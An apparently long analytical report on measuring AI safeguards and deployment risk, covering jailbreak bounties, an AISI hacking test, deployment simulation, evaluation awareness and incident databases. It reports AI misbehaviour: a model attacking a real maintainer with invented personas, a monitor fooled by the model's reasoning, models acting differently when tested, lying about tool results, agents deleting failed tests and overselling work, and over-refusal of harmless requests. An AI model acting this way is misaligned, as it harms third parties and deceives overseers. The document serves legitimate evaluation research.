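A successful attack proves that a failure exists, and the time it took gives some idea of how much effort the next attacker would need. Neither shows how often the failure happens in real use. The rate of one failure in 198,000 attempts comes from paid specialists working on eight set questions. Most malicious users would try less hard, but once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the flaw.

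Failing to find an attack is weaker evidence than finding one. Nobody in Anthropic's paid programme got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would. Yet experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the paid testers' failure that the system had none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also made progress against Fable 5's classifiers in a brief attempt, which is another reason for caution.

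Bug bounties pay outsiders to find and report flaws, so the payouts give a rough price for an attack. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on all five of OpenAI's test questions. xAI's bounty programme covers ordinary security flaws but not model behaviour. The institute found no public programme at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai.

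An unclaimed prize is good evidence only if skilled people had reason to try for it. Someone who thinks 100 hours of work has a one-in-ten chance of winning $35,000 can expect to earn $35 an hour, which is less than many security specialists make. A criminal group or a government might value the same jailbreak at far more than the prize. Anthropic and OpenAI also require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders usually learn only what the companies choose to publish.

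### A test with the safeguards off

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on a hacking exercise in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to find out the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count for Mythos 5.

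In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but warned that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The rate for Mythos 5 was 21% of runs, but that figure predicts little about customer use. The 95% confidence interval would be 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because it assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction.

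The test's implications also depend on the product. Fable 5 has the same weights as the tested model but runs with classifiers, so for Fable 5 this is a pre-mitigation result. AISI says that the tested configuration is not commercially available. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited partners without Fable 5's classifiers. A partner that also gave it a hard task and open internet access would be using a configuration fairly close to the one AISI tested.

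The most informative follow-up would be to repeat AISI's runs with Fable 5's classifiers on. In a similar analysis published in September 2026, Anthropic examined four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during other hacking exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. It calculated that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main cases, and that the filters on its coding agent's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three. This is encouraging for Fable 5, although Anthropic tested its own safeguards and chose them knowing what the attacks looked like.

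Another Anthropic safeguard, which monitors the reasoning a model writes as it works for signs of sabotage or reckless behaviour, did worse. It would have missed the case involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks independently, an attack gets past both only 1% of the time. But if the same false reasoning leads the model to attack and the monitor to approve, the second safeguard adds little protection. An evaluator should test the safeguards together rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

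The classifiers don't show why the model behaved as it did, which matters for tasks without a classifier. In AISI's October account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Just before the attack, the model had been working from a summary of its own progress. The researchers expanded this summary with up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

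With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. When the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions. A mistaken belief therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. The finding also undermines a common kind of safety test, in which testers ask a model what it would do and treat the answer as evidence of its behaviour.

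Adding an explicit instruction not to attack, a safeguard that takes very little effort to add, cut the number of attacks to three in 25 samples. This was a large improvement over the test without the instruction, but it did not reliably prevent attacks. With so few samples, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The researchers suspect that part of this improvement comes from evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognised it was being tested. If so, it could behave worse with real customers than it did in the test.

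Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The test is a reason to want protections around Mythos 5 wherever it works unsupervised, but it does not show how much risk remains for a Fable 5 customer once those protections are on.

### Restricting access, weights and accounts

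Restricted release changes who uses a product, so an absence of incidents among Mythos 5's invited partners would be weak evidence that the vetting works. The developer could separate the effect of access from differences between users by admitting randomly chosen groups of applicants a few months apart.

Governments sometimes create a comparison by accident. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of the model's release in June. An evaluator could check whether the kinds of attacks the model makes easier became less common during the suspension. But the model had been available so briefly that the effect would probably be too small to detect.

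Withholding weights protects all the other safeguards, because a developer cannot take back a copy once outsiders have it. The institute reports that DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have released the weights of their leading models without safeguards that resist tampering. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba keep theirs private, though all except Anthropic have released the weights of weaker or older models.

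The benefit of keeping weights private depends on how much more the private model can do than the best open one. To estimate this benefit, an evaluator could give one group a private model with its safeguards and another group an open model with its safeguards removed, then compare how far each group gets on a suitable stand-in for a dangerous task. If the open model helps just as much, keeping the other model's weights private does little to reduce the risk from that task.

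Account monitoring usually stops misuse only after some has occurred. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and banned accounts that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By then the group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Monitoring presumably prevented further attacks, but the number of banned accounts can't show how many, because it could rise when detection improves or when more criminals are using the model.

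### Over-refusal

One drawback of a safeguard is that it blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers refuse 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. If 10 of those million requests were dangerous and the system caught them all, the other 490 refusals, or 98%, would be of harmless requests. Many people would accept that to block help with weapons that could kill thousands, but probably not to block copyright violations.

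An average also doesn't show whether refusals are concentrated among certain users. If all 500 refusals fell on 5,000 requests from biologists, one in ten of those requests would be blocked. There is some evidence of this pattern, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. The 0.05% figure also doesn't carry over to Fable 5, whose safeguards cover more subjects. Anthropic says only that those safeguards interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions.

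XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, allows a rough comparison between companies. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.94 and Grok 4.3 scored 0.96, even though they refused the most virology questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost none and scored only 0.75. So a model can apparently refuse dangerous virology questions and still be useful for everyday ones. But the everyday questions in XSTest are a poor substitute for those of a working virologist, who is much more likely to run into the safeguard.

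A better test would pair dangerous biology requests with legitimate ones from the same field and report the refusal rate for each. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that SecureBio built for this purpose. Developers can use such a test to find out whether a safeguard distinguishes dangerous requests from legitimate ones or blocks the whole subject.

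### Displacement

Displacement reduces the benefit of a safeguard. If a filter blocks 100 attempts at fraud, 60 of the scammers switch to a rival's chatbot, and the rival is half as useful to them, the filter prevents the equivalent of 70 attempts:

100 − (60 × 0.5) = 70

The developer's records would show all 100 as prevented. A customer may not care where the scammers went, but a regulator should, because the public still suffers the other 30.

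The virology scores suggest that someone whom Claude refuses could get an answer from another company's model. Models from five other companies refused 2% or fewer of the questions, and three of those companies give away the weights of their leading models. This doesn't show how many people use those alternatives or whether the answers are as good.

People can also return to the product that banned them. In 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, but the suspect opened a second account, undetected, and continued planning. Developers should therefore count the people who return as well as the accounts they close, although one case cannot establish how often bans fail.

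Measuring displacement would require developers to share data. When one company tightens its rules on a date its rivals did not know in advance, the rivals could check whether requests that the new rules forbid rise on their own products in the following weeks. Nobody holds records of how people use open models on their own computers, so investigators would have to work backwards from the harm, for example by asking arrested scammers which tools they used.

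### When safeguards permit a riskier release

Safeguards can also raise total risk by making it acceptable to release a more capable model. Anthropic judged the abilities of its Mythos models too dangerous for unrestricted release, then sold the same abilities to the public in Fable 5 once it had classifiers as safeguards.

Suppose that, without classifiers, a new model would cause 30 times as much harm as its predecessor because it is more capable and more people use it. If classifiers prevent 95% of that harm, the new model still causes 1.5 times as much harm as the old one (0.05 × 30). The developer's claim that its classifiers prevent 95% of the harm would be true, even though the release raised total harm by half.

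The fair comparison depends on what the developer would have done without the classifiers. If it would have released the model anyway, the classifiers should be credited with the full 95%. If it would have kept selling the old model instead, any harm the new release adds should count against the developer, minus whatever harm the new model prevents, for instance by finding security flaws before criminals do. Outsiders can rarely know what a company would have done, but its safety framework is some evidence. If the framework forbids releasing a model without a particular safeguard, the protected model should be compared with the realistic alternative of no release, rather than with an unprotected version the company had promised not to sell.

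## Estimating how often failures occur in real use

A developer that releases a more capable model behind classifiers is counting on failures being rare among ordinary customers. Red teaming cannot show whether they are, because it measures how hard a determined attacker has to work. To estimate deployment risk, an outsider needs to know how often the model fails, such as the number of bad replies per 100,000, and most safety tests predict this poorly.

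### Why hard prompts give the wrong frequency

A system's failure rate in use depends on what people ask it:

rate in use = the sum, over all kinds of request, of (share of use × failure rate on that kind)

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations with a chatbot concerns self-harm, and that the chatbot fails in 5% of those and 0.01% of all others. Self-harm conversations then account for 5 failures per 100,000 conversations and the others for about 10, so the true rate is about 15 per 100,000. A test of only self-harm questions would give a rate of 5,000 per 100,000 and miss the two-thirds of failures that occur in other conversations.

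OpenAI's figures suggest that this distortion varies between models, so hard tests often can't show whether a new model is better than the old one. The company's system cards use "challenging prompts", which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compare these results with the rates of the same misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations.

| Misbehaviour | Models | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Unsafe replies in real use, per 100,000 |
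|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | GPT-5, then GPT-5.1 | 1.8%, then 4.1% | 35.2, then 19.7 |
| Hate | GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.2 | 15.9%, then 2.1% | 38.0, then 17.8 |
| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.4 | 7.7%, then 0.0% | 13.2, then 11.4 |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.4 | 0.0%, then 0.0% | 0.8, then 4.6 |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing, yet the failure rate in real use nearly halved. GPT-5.4 passed the challenging prompts on non-violent wrongdoing but still helped with it about 11 times per 100,000 replies in real use. Neither model failed the extremism prompts, so those results did not reflect a more than fivefold rise in failures in real use. These are some of the worse mismatches. Across all 27 comparisons of this kind, results on the challenging prompts changed in the same direction as the real-use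 rate 16 times.

Tests built from hard prompts also miss new kinds of failure, such as what OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Developers had no reason to include this behavior in earlier test suites.

### When a model recognises the test

Models can often distinguish artificial tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked it to sort them into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out its abilities or wanting help with schoolwork.

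A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested during a task, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while working. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, which check for unintended aims and tendencies, compared with 0.018% in real use. The researchers also counted "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work. In an example from OpenAI, a model wrote that its score might depend on certain keywords. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of GPT-5.2's alignment-test samples and in 0.12% of its real conversations.

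Evaluation awareness distorts a test only if it changes what the model does, and it can change the result in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. When the prompt included an extra line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

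*WARP*, a 2026 conference paper, has a larger sample and a better control. It covers six models on four benchmarks of prompt injection against web-browsing agents. On one benchmark, telling the agent it was being evaluated lowered the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while adding unrelated text of the same length did not.

In both cases the model looked safer when it knew about the test. By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that all six models they studied did worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests with similar decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one.

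SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article by a consultant, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test checked whether it respected warnings, and 18% of the time when told that the same test checked whether it resisted prompt injection. The second score may be low because an agent looking for planted instructions can mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen also found that the gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

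*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* describes a similar pattern in an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated them in its reasoning as tests of its abilities than when it treated them as tests of its limits. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score for evaluation awareness by a fixed amount, because the correction would depend on the model, the task and what the model guesses the evaluator wants.

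Developers publish some figures on how often models are aware of being tested, but these are hard to use. For its November models, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found that awareness had done so in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The 43% could include transcripts in which the model behaved better than it would have with a customer and others in which it behaved worse.

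A drop in how often a model mentions being tested is also hard to interpret. The model might be less aware of tests, or it might only show its awareness less, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the trade news site Forkast. At the same level of reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned more often than its predecessor about how it would be graded.

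### Simulating a release in advance

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the problem, lists making tests more like real use as one remedy. Williams and colleagues used real conversations as the test, which is about as realistic as a test can be. Their method, deployment simulation, forecasts how a new model, X, will behave by having it reply to messages that people sent to the current model, Y.

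1. **Sample.** The developer picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y. It strips out identifying details, keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest. The part it keeps is a prefix, h, and D_Y is the distribution of prefixes from Y's users.
2. **Regenerate.** X writes the next reply to each prefix. The notation for the resulting set of replies is X → Y, with the arrow running from the model that writes the reply to the model whose conversations supplied the prefix.
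3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Freeze the graders.** The developer adds any new kinds to its list of categories and fixes the instructions by which an AI grader will recognise each category, c.
5. **Predict.** The share of simulated replies that fall into category c is r_c(X → Y). The developer uses it as the forecast of r_c(X), the rate once X is in real use.
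6. **Check.** After release, the same graders score real conversations with X. The developer then looks for important kinds of misbehaviour that it missed, for changes that went the opposite way from the forecast, and for the size of the errors.

For example, GPT-5.2 helped with violent wrongdoing in about 25 of every 100,000 replies. The 5.4 → 5.2 simulation forecast a rate of 15.9 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, which matched the rate after release.

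Because the prefixes are a random sample of what people ask, each kind of request appears about as often as it does in real use. A failure can turn up without anyone having thought of it beforehand, provided it is common enough and the audit can recognise it. The simulation also contains few signs that it is a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests.

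The method simulates only one reply. If X is more likely than Y to go along with a user's delusion, the user might go further in the next message, and the simulation would not show it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

### How good the forecasts were

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracks 20 categories, of which eleven are content that OpenAI prohibits, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine are mostly deception and other unwanted conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

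Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts come close to real predictions. OpenAI registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the real rate of a prohibited-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, including those without a set of challenging prompts, it was right for 84% of changes that large.

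The 92% and 54% figures come from 13 changes, of which the simulation predicted 12 correctly and the challenging prompts 7. Only four of the 13 come from GPT-5.4. The two methods' predictions differed on five changes, and the simulation was right each time. If neither method were better, there would be about a 6% chance of the same method being right all five times. Three of the five changes concerned extremism, where the challenging prompts had produced no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Including the smaller changes lowers the simulation's score to 20 out of 27, compared with 16 for the challenging prompts.

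The forecasts also matched the size of the real rates fairly well. Half of them were within a factor of about 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast between 6.7 and 15. Across the 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 1 to 2 the same as one from 100 to 200.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

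### Where the forecasts failed

OpenAI's main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this simple forecast of no change. It did not. The scoring rule penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies graded and K is the number that fell into the category. Lower scores are better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The one-sided p-value was 0.66, so there is no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

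A few large hits and misses account for most of the result.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools (misstating or inventing their results) | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
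| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted, so that forecast would have been very useful. But the simulation also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear. Instead it tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A developer that relied on the simulation would have thought the problem was solved. The hypothesis would still fail if calculator hacking were left out of the average, because the error on untrue facts worsened the average even more.

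Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. In the other nine categories, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in three.

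The evidence that it predicts rates better than challenging prompts do is also modest. It did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but this figure includes a correction the team made after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release, scored the same way, did not significantly beat either alternative.

OpenAI registered a no-change forecast for untrue facts of 74 per 100,000, when the real GPT-5.2 rate was 267.7. This single error made the no-change forecast look worse than it was in comparison with the simulation, and correcting it raised the p-value for the main hypothesis from 0.20 to 0.66. The team found the error itself, corrected it even though this weakened its own case, and published both versions, so outsiders should give its favourable results more credit.

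### Separating the sources of error

The forecast for GPT-5.4 could go wrong because GPT-5.4's users asked for different things from GPT-5.2's, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, the researchers also ran 5.4 → 5.4, in which GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own users. For any category:

forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

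The first bracket compares two simulations that differ only in their prefixes, so it measures the error from the change in conversations. The second compares a simulation with reality for the same model and users, so it measures the error from the simulated environment.

Errors from the simulated environment and from using an older model's prefixes can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 10 with GPT-5.4's own prefixes and 20 with GPT-5.2's. The environment cuts the rate to a third, but the older prefixes double it, so the final forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

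The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. This is more encouraging than if users had changed unpredictably, but new ChatGPT forecasts are needed to show that the fix works.

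Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

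A separate model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks also produced misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation as one of the company's regular methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

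### Whose conversations, and whose grader

OpenAI studied its own products and used its own model, GPT-5 Thinking, as the grader. The check after release can't reveal failures that the grader consistently misses, because the same grader scores both the simulation and the real conversations. If it missed half of all dangerous medical advice, it would miss about half in each, and the forecast would still look accurate. Outside human reviewers could test for this by grading a sample themselves.

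The conversations come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study leaves out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and the API through which other firms build on OpenAI's models. A hospital would most likely buy the enterprise version or an app built through the API, so these rates do not cover the product it would use. Someone planning a crime may also be more likely to use a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing.

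Very rare failures also can't be estimated. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, from which the team concludes that none occurred more often than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes that the audit would detect every new kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity comes from one case, in which running it on a simulation of GPT-5.1 would have caught calculator hacking before release.

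A misbehaviour rate also doesn't measure how harmful the misbehaviour is. GPT-5.4 committed calculator hacking 35.2 times per 100,000 replies and produced prohibited sexual content involving minors 12.3 times, but few people would consider calculator hacking the bigger problem.

### Repeating the method with public conversations

Outsiders don't have a developer's private user conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the resulting rates with those in real use.

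The estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues calculated an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. That is a small loss of accuracy given that the WildChat data is two to three years old. Individual estimates can be much worse, since Sheahan and Carroll's 95% range extends to a factor of 11 in either direction.

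WildChat can also reveal faults that did not exist when people wrote the conversations. GPT-5.1 committed calculator hacking in these conversations at a rate similar to its rate in real use. The method is weaker for choosing between two models. It identified the model with the lower real rate in a category 63.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

A model's private reasoning helps a grader decide whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake, but outsiders usually cannot see it. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, though it made estimates of how often models conceal uncertainty about three times worse. Outsiders using the API may also get different safeguards from the full set ChatGPT uses. This test did not measure that handicap, because Sheahan and Carroll ran OpenAI's models with the full set.

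The method did worst in six categories that the researchers link to work with tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6, because these are six of the eight misalignment categories. Most likely, a few extreme errors account for most of the larger figure. Either way, WildChat is a poor guide to how agents behave, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and 3% are a single greeting.

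### Fifteen models from four developers

Researchers can use public conversations to test competing products on the same ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, including OpenAI. The developers have different rules on permitted content, so Sheahan and Carroll did not use OpenAI's categories. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, and ranked the models by how often their replies did.

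They then compared the ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that works very differently. Petri uses AI to invent long conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct, such as deception or resistance to human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates. The rank correlation was 0.973, and both methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

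The two rankings may agree because everyday conversations reveal a general tendency that also governs a model's behavior when the stakes are high. If so, a customer could learn something about rare and dangerous failures from a cheap test on ordinary requests. A more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as made-up facts or badly judged refusals, drive both rankings. In that case, the agreement would be little evidence about serious misconduct, and Petri's overall score would be a less pure measure of such misconduct than its design suggests. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right.

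The cautious reading seems safer for now, because both methods show a similar trend over time, and a general difference between older and newer models could produce much of their agreement. A better test would compare models released within a few months of each other and use only Petri's results on serious misconduct.

OpenAI's model was also grading OpenAI's products. It was not told which company had produced each set of replies, but it may favour answers that follow the policies it was trained on. Replacing it with o3 changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also from OpenAI and could share this bias. The agreement with a rival's tool is better evidence against strong favouritism. Repeating the grading with judges from the other three developers would be inexpensive and give stronger evidence.

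The validation against real use covers only OpenAI. WildChat's users chose to talk to ChatGPT, so their requests may be more like those of ChatGPT's customers than those of Claude's or Gemini's. Other developers could find out whether the result holds for their models by running the same check on their own users' private conversations.

### Coding agents at work

For agents, outsiders can sometimes read records of real work instead of simulating it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), written for Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour, uses about 8,600 sessions in which agents wrote software. Some came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff.

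An AI judge looked for two kinds of misconduct, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means giving a false or overconfident account of the work. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Monitor evasion means weakening checks on the work without the user's permission, for instance by adding code to the main version of a program without approval. The judge marked a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences.

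| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

These rates are measured in different units from ChatGPT's, which look far lower. An agent's session can contain hundreds of actions, any of which could count as a failure, while OpenAI's graders scored one reply at a time.

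The gap between the two collections is more informative. The same judge found severe overselling about 18 times as often in the public sessions as in Transluce's. Differences in the models, tasks or users' skill could contribute to the gap. Zhang warns against using the data to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. A hospital whose programmers use coding agents would learn more by running a similar judge on records of its own coding sessions than from either column.

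## Reading the record of incidents after release

Records of conversations and coding sessions can show how often a system misbehaves, but they rarely show whether anyone was harmed. Outsiders depend on news stories, lawsuits, police inquiries and developers' disclosures to learn about harm. To compare two products on this evidence, an evaluator has to decide what counts as an incident, judge whether the product helped cause each one, divide the number of incidents by the amount of use, and allow for incidents that nobody found or disclosed.

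### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms linked to AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The database's editors do not judge whether each allegation is true. They put harms that have not happened yet in a separate category. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also separates incidents from "hazards" that could plausibly lead to an incident.

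Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other published source to the AI Incident Database, which encourages people to submit when in doubt. An editor then checks that the source describes a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, and a real harm or near harm. Later articles about the same event go under the existing entry. By October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*).

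To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only or main cause.

The database usually has no record of a safeguard that worked. Editors can record a near harm if a scammer clones someone's voice and a bank clerk stops the victim's transfer, but they have no event to record if the voice-cloning product refuses the scammer's request.

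An entry can also represent almost any amount of harm. In January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Atherton and McGregor advise editors not to create a separate incident for every image in a campaign, so a simple count could give this episode the same weight as one court filing with invented citations.

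xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. But the policy set rules for users and did not promise that Grok would refuse such requests. After the scandal, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It could presumably have done both earlier. Outsiders could estimate the scale only because Grok posted the images publicly. If a private chatbot had made them, its developer might have been the only one able to count them.

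Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably overrepresents rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, measured how much this matters for driverless cars. California requires companies that test them to report collisions within ten days, so the researchers had a much fuller record to compare with the database.

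From January 2019 to February 2025, California received up to 22 collision reports a month. The database had at most four incidents in any month and none in more than half of the months. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays of up to six months never raised it above 0.20. Some mismatch is reasonable, because California's reports include minor scrapes that no journalist would cover. But someone using only the database would have had almost no idea when collisions were becoming more common.

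### Dividing by use

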